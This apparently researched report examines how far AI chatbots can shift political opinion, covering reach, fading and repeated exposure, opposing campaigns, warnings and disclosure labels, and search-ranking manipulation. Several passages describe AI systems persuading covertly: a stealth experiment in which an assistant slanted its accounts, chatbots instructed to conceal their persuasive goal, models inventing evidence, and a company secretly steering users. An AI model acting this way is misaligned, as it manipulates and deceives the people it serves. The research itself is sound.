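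Chatbots are also harder to scale than YouTube ads. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. YouTube estimated that a month-long advertising campaign could reach 42 million viewers, which would persuade about 21,000 people even under the 1% assumption.

### Exposure and persuasiveness

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues from differences like these that a message's total impact usually depends more on how many people see it than on how much it moves each of them. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

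The evidence on AI broadly fits this argument. In the large experiments, one conversation shifted opinion by between about 1.4 scale points, in the American presidential race, and an estimated 15.9, for the best combination of methods on British policy issues, a ratio of about eleven. In the table above, even with heavy clustering, monthly reach runs from 0.3% of users for voting advice to 20% for politics in general, a ratio of nearly seventy. A forecaster who has to guess a model's reach therefore has a very uncertain forecast, even after measuring how persuasive the model is to within 10%.

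The stealth experiment seems to be an exception, because weak persuasion explained more of the gap than limited reach did. But Velez and colleagues had deliberately chosen a topic that comes up often. Their result also suggests that reach and persuasiveness can trade off, because messages that are easy to slip into many conversations are brief and persuade little.

Reach may not stay low, which is the main objection to relying on today's figures. Pew found that chatbot use had grown substantially since the summer of 2024. Many people who never open a chatbot also read AI-written text when they search the web. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults now see these summaries at least sometimes. That is nearly ten times the share who were using chatbots for election information, although most of the summaries presumably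 have nothing to do with politics. Personal agents could extend reach further if they prepare a daily briefing or suggest topics without being asked, as the assistant in the stealth experiment did.

Wider exposure to AI text, such as search summaries, would not have the same effect as a persuasive conversation with an AI assistant. These summaries are short, and readers usually can't argue with them. At most, a summary resembles the 200-word message in the *Science* experiments, but participants had to read that message, while people searching can skip the summary.

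Growing use also doesn't help every persuader equally. OpenAI does not allow political advertisements in ChatGPT and prohibits campaigns from using its products for mass messaging, so a campaign cannot simply buy access to ChatGPT's users. Campaigns are trying to influence the material assistants find. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that strategists have begun publishing more material in formats that chatbots are more likely to draw on, such as bullet points. It also reported that Velez thinks current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media.

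## Repeated exposure and how long effects last

In the working equation, M consists of the dose (how many persuasive conversations each person has) and the persistence (how long the effects last). A forecaster cannot infer either from the number of people who discuss politics with an assistant.

Most survey experiments measure the effect of one conversation within minutes of its end. A forecast that treats this measurement as the total effect overestimates the influence on a voter who has a single conversation in spring and votes in November, and may underestimate it for someone who has a similar conversation every week.

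### What remains after weeks and months

Two of the AI studies followed up with both people who had talked with an AI and people who had met a human persuader. The table gives their results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Persuader | Effect right away | Effect at follow-up | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Chen and colleagues (five-point scale) | 0.363 | 0.206 (0.14 to 0.27) after five weeks | 57% |
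| Video of a teacher, same study | 0.349 | 0.196 (0.12 to 0.27) after five weeks | 56% |
| AI, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (scale points) | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) after 5 to 10 months | 14% |
| Human persuaders, same study | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) after 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The chatbot's effect faded about as fast as the video's, so there is no sign here that a conversation persuades people for longer than a video does. The share of the effect that remained also depends on the measure. Chen and colleagues' figures in the table average three questions about immigration. On the main question alone, only about 40% of the increase in supporters remained. Some people who had only barely become supporters may have returned to opposition or indifference after a small change of mind.

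Other studies found similar persistence after a month. In the *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. In Lin and colleagues' experiment on the American presidential election, roughly one third remained, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The immediate effects there were already small. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters moved almost four points toward Trump and Trump voters about 2.3 points toward Harris, and a third of either shift is about one point.

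Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in political preferences. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot answered people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 22%, and the reduction was still there two months later. The effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade without counterevidence. Someone who has learned that a key piece of evidence is false has a reason to keep the new belief, while a preference between two candidates depends on many things that keep changing.

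A conversation can also leave people less sure of a view without changing which side they are on. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken their views, or talked about something other than politics. The conversations lowered confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it. People who are less confident might be easier to persuade next time, although this experiment did not test a second conversation.

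The effect on behavior faded too. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and again let them donate some of it. Neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on donations.

Dropout makes all these figures less certain. Of Chen and colleagues' 5,198 participants, 3,412 (66%) answered the second survey. If the effect vanished completely among the missing third, about 37% of it would remain across all participants, instead of 57%. That assumption is pessimistic, but the returned answers can't rule it out. In the longer follow-up, 2,782 of 4,055 people (69%) returned. They were as likely to return after talking with an AI as after talking with a person. This makes dropout less likely to bias the comparison between the two, but we still don't know how the missing people's opinions changed.

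Effects also seem to fade more slowly over time. If 60% of an effect disappeared every month, only 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found 14% remaining after a median of ten months, and even the bottom of their interval implies 3%. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on newspaper opinion pieces that found the same pattern over a shorter period. About half the effect was gone after ten days, and the rest held for up to a month. This is likely because people soon forget most of what they heard but remember a few arguments.

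Some effects do not last. In the stealth experiment, about 60% of the effect of the slanted account of social media remained after three weeks, and almost none after nine. Baum and colleagues also cite studies of campaign advertising and other highly polarized subjects in which most of the effect faded quickly. On such subjects, people keep encountering new information, some of which contradicts the original message.

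### Monthly conversations in a simple model

A small calculation shows how dose and persistence combine. Suppose that one conversation moves a person by 10 scale points, that 40% of any accumulated change remains a month later, and that the effects of separate conversations add up. If A is the total change just after one conversation, the total just after the next is

10 + 0.4 × A.

The first conversation gives 10 points, the second brings the total to 14, the third to 15.6 and the fourth to 16.2. The total stops growing when each month's loss equals the 10 points that the next conversation adds:

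A = 10 + 0.4 × A, so A = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7.

The person reaches this peak only just after each conversation, and the total falls to 6.7 points just before the next one. If fading is steady through the month, the average is 10.9. A poll on a random day would therefore show about the same change as a survey experiment shows after a single conversation. The forecast's two mistakes, ignoring repetition and ignoring fading, happen to cancel at one conversation a month.

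The figures are lower if later conversations have less effect than the first. People might have a limit beyond which no argument moves them, and each conversation might move them the same fraction of the remaining distance to it. A repeated conversation might only remind people of what they had forgotten, bringing the effect back to the original 10 points. Or each later conversation might have half the effect of the first because the best arguments are no longer new.

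| Assumption about later conversations | Just after a conversation | Just before the next | Average over the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add in full | 16.7 | 6.7 | 10.9 |
| Change approaches a limit of 20 points | 12.5 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| Each conversation restores the original 10 points | 10.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Each has half the effect of the first | 8.3 | 3.3 | 5.5 |

In the last row, the long-run peak is lower than the effect of the first conversation, but repetition still keeps the change from fading toward zero. Dividing the averages by 10 gives M, which ranges from about 0.5 to 1.1 for a forecast about an ordinary day.

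All four rows assume that 60% of the accumulated change disappears every month, however old it is, which does not match the results of the long follow-up. Suppose instead that 40% of each conversation's effect remains after the first month and then shrinks by 11% a month, leaving 14% of the original effect after ten months. If effects still add in full, the total reaches 36 points after a year of monthly conversations and eventually levels off near 46. The interval for the long follow-up gives a range of 26 to 93 points for that final level.

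A change of 46 points would move someone from the middle of the scale almost to the end. It is hard to believe that a monthly chat could do this to most people on any issue they care about, so there is reason to doubt that effects add in full for long. If they did, the total change would be implausibly large even if each effect slowly faded. A one-month follow-up is also weak evidence about the long run, because the same 40% is compatible with a peak of 17 points or of 46, depending on what happens to the remaining effect after that.

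### Whether effects add up

Evidence from repeated exposure could show which row of the table is closest to the truth. Baum and colleagues tried to collect such evidence for partisan news. In November 2017, they gave people either an article about legalizing marijuana, written in the style of Fox News or MSNBC, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later, people read another article, and a week after that they only answered questions. Of the 7,393 people who started, 4,526 finished.

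The Fox article moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.14 SD at first (0.00 to 0.27), and the effect was still present two weeks later, at 0.22 SD (0.07 to 0.37). The two intervals overlap, so the apparent growth may be noise. In two later experiments about breaking up large technology companies, some effects were still detectable after a week, though 62% of participants in one experiment and 46% in the other had dropped out by then.

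The experiment provided almost no evidence about whether effects accumulate. It had nine combinations of first and second article, with at most 148 people in each. The effect of two Fox articles could have been anything from about five times the effect of one article in the opposite direction to six times in the expected direction. Baum and colleagues calculated that even if a second article worked as well as the first, they would need 11,028 people to detect its extra effect in a study with only three groups, and 33,083 with all nine. They concluded that most researchers could not run such an experiment.

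Measuring the effect of repeated exposure may be feasible for AI because the effects are larger. The number of people an experiment needs falls with the square of the effect it has to detect. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 SD and the overt conversation about basic income by 0.36 SD, so an experiment that needed 11,028 people with the article would need about 1,600 with the conversation. If a second conversation took place a month later, when 40% of the first effect remained, the total effect would be only 1.4 times that of one conversation. Detecting the difference would take about 10,000 people, still a small fraction of the 76,977 in the *Science* experiments.

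In the closest existing study, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults discussed climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation with the same model once a week for four weeks. All participants had all four conversations, so the study has no comparison group that had only one conversation or none. Participants reported after each session how much their opinion had changed, but such reports cannot separate persuasion from the effects of other events during the month.

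Some smaller pieces of evidence suggest that repeated exposure has diminishing returns. Baum and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second exposure to partisan news polarized people further, but by less than the first, and another in which repeating a news story's framing had no additional effect. The stealth experiment also found no larger effect among people with more predicted opportunities for persuasion, though this test was too weak to provide much evidence.

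Within a single conversation, each additional claim also tends to add less. In the experiments with debaters, an AI limited to human speed made about 12 checkable claims and moved opinion by roughly 9.7 scale points, or 0.8 points per claim. Without the limit, it made about 37 claims and moved opinion by 13.9 points, so the extra 25 claims added about 0.17 points each. Across all the human and AI persuaders in those experiments, persuasion closely tracked the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount.

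People also change their minds less often as a conversation continues. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) recorded each change of position by people and a language model during long discussions. Changes became rarer with every turn, and from the twenty-first turn onward both the people and the model mostly kept their positions. An hour of conversation is therefore unlikely to change opinions six times as much as ten minutes.

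Rani and colleagues summarize research on the illusory truth effect, a well-established finding that people judge a claim to be more accurate after hearing it several times, even when they know enough to reject it. A chatbot that repeats one claim for months could therefore make its users more likely to think the claim is true. But that is a smaller step than changing their view of a policy, and the studies of repeated news stories, which measured attitudes, found that repeated exposure added little.

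On balance, the evidence supports the rows with diminishing returns better than full addition. Nobody has measured how much the effect shrinks from one political conversation with an AI to the next. That probably depends on whether the chatbot offers new arguments, so the effect may shrink more slowly for a model that can produce them every week than for an advertisement that never changes.

### Familiarity, trust and personalization

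Diminishing returns could be weaker, or even reversed, if people come to trust an assistant more the longer they use it. An assistant with access to months of a user's conversations could also identify which arguments work on that user. If so, experiments with unfamiliar chatbots would underestimate how persuasive a familiar one could be.

The first part of the argument has some support. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked people to seek relationship advice from a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each participant to a model that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of the participant's answers to a long questionnaire, or one with no personal information. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the analysis covers 992.

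In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session and rated it as more competent and more useful. Their reported willingness to follow its advice also rose by about 0.08 SD per session, or a third of an SD between the first day and the last. The SD here reflects how much a person's answers vary from day to day, so these figures are not comparable with the effects on political opinion above. Since everybody used a model, we cannot tell how much of the increase came from the conversations rather than from answering the same questions every day.

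Personalization had a much smaller effect. Closeness and perceived competence grew at the same rate with and without it. After the first session, people with a personalized model were 0.35 to 0.41 SD less willing to follow its advice than people with the ordinary one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon may put people off. The group whose model had the questionnaire summary caught up over the week.

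That experiment was about relationship advice, which people had sought. Political arguments that users did not ask for may not have the same benefit, and other evidence gives little reason to expect it. In the stealth experiment, trust in the assistant rose only slightly during the four weeks of familiarization, and the assistant's later attempts to persuade still had little effect.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested whether personal context and a warm tone made an assistant more persuasive when arguing against expert recommendations. The neutral assistant without personal context was the most persuasive. People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but neither feature increased persuasion by raising trust. Personalization also added little in the *Science* experiments, at most one scale point with any method. Those models had only a participant's starting opinion,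 reasons and a handful of traits, far less than an assistant could collect over a year of conversations.

Trust may also start so high that it has little room to grow. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were more likely to agree with an AI adviser than with a human one from the first trial, and the rate did not rise detectably with experience. An adviser that always argued for the truth won agreement 90% of the time, while one that argued for the truth only half the time won it 55% of the time. The results suggest that people mostly lose rather than gain trust in an AI adviser over time, and that they lose it faster when the adviser misleads them. A company that used a trusted assistant to spread falsehoods would therefore reduce that trust.

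Repeated use might still make people depend on an assistant's judgment. Over a month, Rani and colleagues had 67 people judge whether news items were real, first with an AI's help and then without it. The help raised accuracy by 21% during the sessions. But when people judged new items alone right afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in the fourth week than at the start. The sample is small, and people's accuracy before they got help in each session did not change significantly, so the decline may not reflect a lasting loss of skill. If dependence develops, its effect on political opinion would show up only after long use.

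### Exposure lasting years

The evidence on AI covers eight weeks of repeated exposure in the stealth experiment and follow-ups of up to ten months after individual conversations. Many people will use assistants for years, and some will grow up with them.

A longer experiment would be hard to run. If 10% of participants left each month, only 8% would remain after two years, and they would probably be unrepresentative of the original group. The control group would keep using other assistants, which may have slants of their own. The models would also change, so a result from 2026 might apply to a product that no longer exists by the time the experiment ends.

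An AI company could avoid some of these problems by randomly varying its assistant's instructions across millions of users and surveying a different small sample every few months, so nobody would have to stay in a panel. But secretly steering users' political views for years would be hard to justify, and users who knew about it might respond differently. A more acceptable experiment would compare ways of answering political questions that users had agreed to try, such as giving one recommendation or setting out both sides.

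Shorter studies could still narrow the range. Following up with the same people one, three, six and twelve months after a single conversation would show how quickly fading slows, which accounts for the difference between 17 and 46 points in the model. Randomly assigning some of them to a second or third conversation on the same issue would show how much each one adds. Neither study would show whether years of use change how people form opinions, for example by making them consult an assistant before they talk to anyone else. In a possible early sign of this, Akbulut and colleagues found that after five days, people in two of their three groups felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice.

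## Competing messages and resistance to persuasion

Most of the effects described so far come from a single persuader arguing for one side. In the working equation, N is the share of such an effect that remains after opponents reply and people resist persuasion.

N can fall below one for several reasons, and a simplified version of Zaller's receive-accept-sample model helps to distinguish them. Suppose a person can think of four reasons to support a policy and four to oppose it, and their chance of expressing support in a survey equals the share of reasons that favor the policy, here 50%. If a chatbot offers two more reasons for support and the person accepts both, six of the ten reasons favor the policy and the chance rises to 60%.

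If an opponent then gives the person two reasons on the other side, the person has six of each and the chance falls back to 50%. If the person already knew 20 reasons on each side, the chatbot's two reasons raise the chance only to 22 in 42, or 52%. If the person notices that the chatbot is pushing a view and accepts only one of its reasons, the chance is 5 in 9, or 56%.

A forecast should treat opposing messages, prior information and resistance separately. If the experiment used the same issue as the forecast, T already reflects prior information, so lowering N to account for it would count it twice. Opposing messages depend on what other campaigners do, which an experiment with one chatbot cannot measure. Resistance depends partly on what people know about the chatbot, which companies, governments and journalists can change.

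### One-sided and two-sided flows

In Zaller's 1991 version of the model, citizens receive two opposing flows of messages at once. When nearly all messages point one way, attentive people tend to move furthest in that direction because they hear the most. When both flows are strong, attentive people hear both and mostly accept the one that fits their predispositions. Attentive liberals and conservatives then move apart, while average opinion may hardly change.

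The Vietnam War was Zaller's main example. In 1964, when most American leaders backed the war, attentive liberals supported it more than inattentive ones did. By 1970 the antiwar message was also strong, and attentive liberals had largely turned against the war. The Canadian election study described earlier is a reason for caution about this pattern.

Political communication is in many cases one-sided, at least for a time, as Zaller notes in *Two-sided information flows*, a chapter of his 1992 book.

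### Hearing both sides in an experiment

Framing experiments vary which aspect of an issue a message stresses, and some test what happens when one person hears both sides. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people whether to allow a rally by an extremist group. The question stressed free speech, the risk of violence, or both. People who heard both frames were more likely to choose the answer that fitted their values than people who heard only one.

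In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) also varied the strength of the arguments. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly canceled out, but a strong argument beat a weak one even when participants saw the weak one more often. Whether opposing arguments cancel out therefore depends more on their strength than on how often people hear them.

In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same researchers separated the opposing messages in time. People typically gave more weight to the latest message because they could no longer recall the earlier arguments as easily. This was less true of people who formed an opinion while reading. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) list several other studies in which the latest message had the advantage, which would favor whoever dominates the end of a debate. But in their own experiment, on health care policy, the first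 frame had the lasting influence when participants could choose what else to read, and people tended to reject later frames. People also choose what to ask a chatbot, so someone persuaded early might ask questions whose answers confirm the new view.

There seems to be no comparable experiment with political chatbots. In the large studies described above, including the Harris-Trump experiment, no participant talked with AIs on both sides.

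The nearest evidence comes from research on how people could supervise AI systems. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read. Judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw only the question. But the models could prove the correct answer by quoting the story, and many policy disputes have no correct answer and no text that could settle them.

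A political version would need four groups, with people talking to an AI that argues for the policy, an AI that argues against it, both, or neither. If the effects add up, the change in the group that talks to both AIs should equal the sum of the changes in the two groups that talk to only one. Randomizing the order and the delay would show whether the later AI has an advantage.

### Will opposing AIs cancel?

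Both sides will have AI, which is one reason to expect little net change in public opinion. For the effects to cancel, the two sides need access to equally good systems and equal skill in using them. They also need to reach the same people at about the same time.

Suppose campaign A's chatbot talks with a random 20% of voters and raises their support for a ballot measure by 5 scale points. Campaign B's chatbot talks with an independently chosen random 20% and lowers their support by 5. Then 16% of voters talk only with A's chatbot, 16% only with B's, and 4% with both. If the effects cancel for people who talk with both, 32% of voters have moved by 5 points but average support is unchanged, so a pollster who saw only the average might conclude that the chatbots persuaded nobody.

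The next table changes one thing at a time. Each contribution is reach multiplied by the effect on a person reached, in scale points.

| Situation | From A | From B | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaigns are equal | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| B reaches only 10% of voters | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| B uses people as persuasive as elite debaters | +1.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| B's conversations took place a month earlier, and 40% of their effect remains | +1.0 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
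| B does not campaign | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |

For campaign A, N is one minus the ratio of B's contribution to A's. It ranges from 0 to 1 in the table and would be negative if B contributed more than A. N depends on the opponent, so a forecaster cannot look up a general value for it.

Equal access to the software is fairly plausible, given how persuasive small open models can become with training. A campaign that relies on people would be at a disadvantage. The table assumes the same ratio between the effects of elite debaters and AI as in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. In those experiments, none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the persuader's side, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The table overstates what B could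 achieve, because elite debaters are rare and could not talk with a fifth of all voters.

AI's advantage over people was smaller among participants who initially agreed more. It was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Using AI instead of people would therefore help a campaign much less if it talked mainly with its own supporters.

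The same chatbot can be more persuasive on one side of an issue than on the other. In the overt conversations about basic income, arguments against the policy moved its supporters about twice as far as arguments for it moved its opponents. If both effects carried over to a campaign that reached equal numbers of supporters and opponents, support would fall even though both sides used the same chatbot.

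The example also assumes that both campaigns draw their audiences from the whole electorate. Suppose instead that A's 20% all belong to the half of voters who already lean toward A, and B's 20% to the other half. Each half then moves 2 points in opposite directions, so the average is unchanged but the gap between the halves grows by 4 points. A forecast that assumed the campaigns cancel out would be right about average opinion but wrong about polarization.

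### Where cancellation is least likely

Competition between assistants cannot remove a slant that they all share, because a user who switches between them gets the same slant again. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) cites several studies in which language models leaned left on American political issues. Experiments with models instructed to persuade do not measure how far such a slant moves opinion.

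Rival assistants are less able to offset the influence of one that dominates the market. If OpenAI steered ChatGPT, which 44% of American adults use, toward one side of an issue, and a rival used by 10% pushed the other side equally hard, the rival would offset less than a quarter of the effect. Newspapers and politicians could also respond, but only after someone noticed the steering.

On some issues, nobody organizes an opposition. For example, a company may care a great deal about a technical regulation that its potential opponents have never heard of. T also tends to be larger on unfamiliar issues, so a forecaster who assumes that competing messages always cancel out would make the largest errors on issues like these.

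It may also be easier to argue for a true claim than against it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. In the first of two experiments, with 1,290 people, the usual conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A side with no evidence should therefore have trouble persuading people when the other side has plenty.

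But the *Science* experiments found that an AI can invent evidence without becoming less persuasive, and this experiment did not compare true claims with false ones. The truth may have an advantage only when an opponent can expose the fabrication, as the debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could by quoting the story. Where the truth does have an advantage, two equally capable AIs arguing opposite sides would move opinion toward the better-supported answer rather than cancel each other out.

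### When people know that a chatbot wants to persuade them

People can resist persuasion without hearing the other side. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to ensure users know they are talking with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade.

In one experiment, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Researchers randomly assigned them to see no notice, a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated, or the label together with the chatbot's instructions. The instructions included the side to argue for, the method to use and a direction to conceal the chatbot's goal. Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 scale points without a notice, 13.1 with the label alone and 6.3 with the label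 and instructions. After statistical adjustment, adding the instructions to the label reduced the increase by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3).

Because every group talked with the persuasive chatbot, only the differences between the groups are randomized comparisons.

The label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% said they had talked with an AI, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions did tell people something new, and those who read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but their opinions still moved about half as far as the others'.

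A much vaguer warning may also help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48% on average. In one experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI in general did not fall significantly.

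Warnings reduced the shift by an average of 48%, but the average reduction in scale points was 2.1, only a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. The shift without a warning varied widely between topics and experiments, and averaging percentages weights them differently than averaging points does. "About half" is a fair summary of the percentages, but an unreliable way to calculate by how many points a warning would reduce the shift on a particular issue.

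People are also less persuaded by a chatbot when they are told it favors the other party. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits make a country poorer. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement with the belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was 28% less than the 1.20-point fall in the group that read nothing. They were also less likely to completely reverse their view (22%, compared with 34%).

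The participants who received this message wrote more and argued more, which supports the idea that it made them defend their side rather than disengage. In this experiment, resistance meant keeping a belief that most experts think is wrong.

Training people can have the same drawback. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model being trained. The lesson made them harder to persuade whether the AI's purpose was ethical or unethical. It also raised their measured AI literacy, but neither literacy nor trust in AI explained why they were harder to persuade.

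In one experiment, however, advance warning did not detectably reduce persuasion. Costello and colleagues told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory. Their belief still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 among participants who weren't told. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, so the warning could still have moderately reduced the effect. Halving the effect would make a difference of about 5.5 points, which is near the edge of the researchers' interval.

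If the difference from the political experiments is real, the type of belief may explain it. Someone who learns that a chatbot is selective has good reason to discount its case for a housing policy, since it probably left out good arguments against the policy. The chatbot's selectiveness is a weaker reason to dismiss a document that contradicts a conspiracy theory. The announcement also revealed less than the notice in the British experiment, which disclosed that the chatbot had instructions to hide its goal.

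### Penalties for the campaign

People may also turn against the campaign that sends a chatbot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to imagine that a campaign they disagreed with contacted them about an issue important to them. The study varied whether a person or a chatbot would talk with them and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

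People found the outreach less acceptable when it used a chatbot, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the United States and 0.55 in the United Kingdom. They also thought less of the organization behind it and said they would be more likely to avoid future campaigns. An openly persuasive aim had similar effects. The researchers had expected a persuasive chatbot to provoke a worse reaction than these two effects added together, but it did not. In the United Kingdom, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two.

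Stated willingness to take part was the same for a chatbot as for a person, but a campaign could still have trouble finding participants. Average willingness was near the middle of the scale, yet fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advertisement for a chatbot sent it at least two messages.

### Resistance outside a survey

The experiments on warnings have the same problems of external validity as those on persuasion. Participants in the British study read the notice just before the conversation, and 98% of those who saw only the label could recall it afterwards. Someone who uses an assistant every day may stop reading such notices within a week. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect could weaken with repetition. The warning would also protect people less over time if they forgot it sooner than they forgot the chatbot's arguments.

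Part of the measured resistance may be a kind of demand effect. A participant who has just read that an AI was told to change their mind may repeat their earlier rating to show independence, even if the arguments influenced them somewhat. The true reduction in persuasion would then be smaller than the reported one.

Other features of the surveys could also understate resistance. The British participants had to stay for at least two rounds, but a voter who learns that a campaign has sent a chatbot can close the window. If some voters do, the notice would reduce R as well as the effect on those who stay. Paying participants to use the assistant may also have hidden some resistance in the stealth experiment. Velez and colleagues expect consumers to react more strongly if a company turns to overt persuasion.

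A persuader who wants to stay hidden will not publish its instructions, so a law would have to require it to disclose its intent, and someone would have to check that the published instructions are the real ones. Schools and news organizations can give general warnings without the persuader's cooperation, but they cannot make sure that people remember the warnings when someone is trying to persuade them.

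Accusations of political bias may carry over best, because politicians already make them in public. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Donald Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", while prominent Democrats have criticized biases in the data it learns from. Even in the group that read nothing beforehand, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think that ChatGPT was biased against their party. T as measured in 2026 therefore already reflects some of this resistance, and a forecaster should lower N only for suspicion that develops later. Each party could come to trust a different assistant. People would then resist the assistant they associate with their opponents and accept more from their own, and opposing AIs would no longer reach the same audience.

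## How search-ranking experiments became claims about millions of votes

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers used online experiments to estimate how many votes search engines could shift. In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments in which the order of search results changed people's choice between political candidates. They called this the search engine manipulation effect (SEME). Four years later, President Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that Google had manipulated up to 16 million votes in the 2016 election. The experiments were well designed in several respects, and later ones had similar results. Most of the errors came afterwards, from misreading one statistic and from the assumptions needed to apply it to a whole country.

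### The same thirty results in a different order

Epstein reprinted the original paper in *America's Digital Shield* (2023), as part of his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. The paper's five experiments had 4,556 participants in total. Epstein and Robertson built a simulated search engine that looked much like Google and offered 30 real search results, six to a page. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, said whom they would vote for, spent up to 15 minutes looking for information, and then answered the same questions again.

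In the four experiments with Americans, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. One group saw the web pages most favorable to one candidate first and those most favorable to the opponent last. Another group saw the reverse order, and the control group saw an order that favored neither candidate. Everyone could open all 30 pages, so the groups differed only in the ranking.

The Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the 2010 candidates for prime minister of Australia. Epstein and Robertson picked a foreign election so that participants would be undecided, and most knew almost nothing about either candidate. Three of these experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each, and the fourth was online with 2,100. For the fifth experiment, they recruited 2,150 undecided voters in India during the 2014 parliamentary election. The search results favored Rahul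 Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group. The Indian voters rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10.

Few people seemed to notice the slant. In the later experiments, the researchers disguised it by putting one page that favored the opponent in third place. In India, 99.5% of participants showed no awareness of the slant. But the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had bothered people, and they acknowledge that this question probably missed some who had noticed.

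### What vote manipulation power measures

Epstein and Robertson summarized each experiment with a statistic they called vote manipulation power (VMP). Let x be the number of people who supported the candidate favored by their search results before the search, added up across the groups with slanted results, and let x′ be the number afterwards. Then

VMP = (x′ − x) ÷ x.

In the first San Diego experiment, each group had 34 people. In the group whose results favored Gillard, her supporters rose from 8 before the search to 22 after it. In the group whose results favored Abbott, his rose from 23 to 24. Together, the favored candidates had 31 supporters before the search (x) and 46 after it (x′), so VMP is 15 ÷ 31, or 48%. They gained 15 supporters among 68 people, which is 22%, but a reader could easily take the 48% to mean that the rankings changed the minds of almost half the participants.

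VMP is larger than the net share of people who switched to the favored candidate because it divides by that candidate's initial supporters, not by everyone who saw the slanted results. In a two-way race that starts evenly split, those supporters are half the group, so VMP is twice the net share. The large online experiment started close to an even split. The favored candidates gained 260 supporters among 1,400 people, or 18.6%, and the VMP was 37.1%.

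In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticized VMP on these grounds and pointed out that it also ignores the control group and hides differences between candidates. In the online experiment, Gillard gained 25% of the group whose results favored her, while Abbott gained only 13% of the group whose results favored him.

The control group accounts for almost all of that difference. Gillard also gained 6% there, where the ranking was neutral, presumably because she came across better on the web pages. Relative to the control group's change, the slanted ranking gained Gillard about 18 percentage points and Abbott about 19. This supports the experiment's main finding that, with unfamiliar candidates, ranking alone moved nearly one person in five, whichever candidate it favored.

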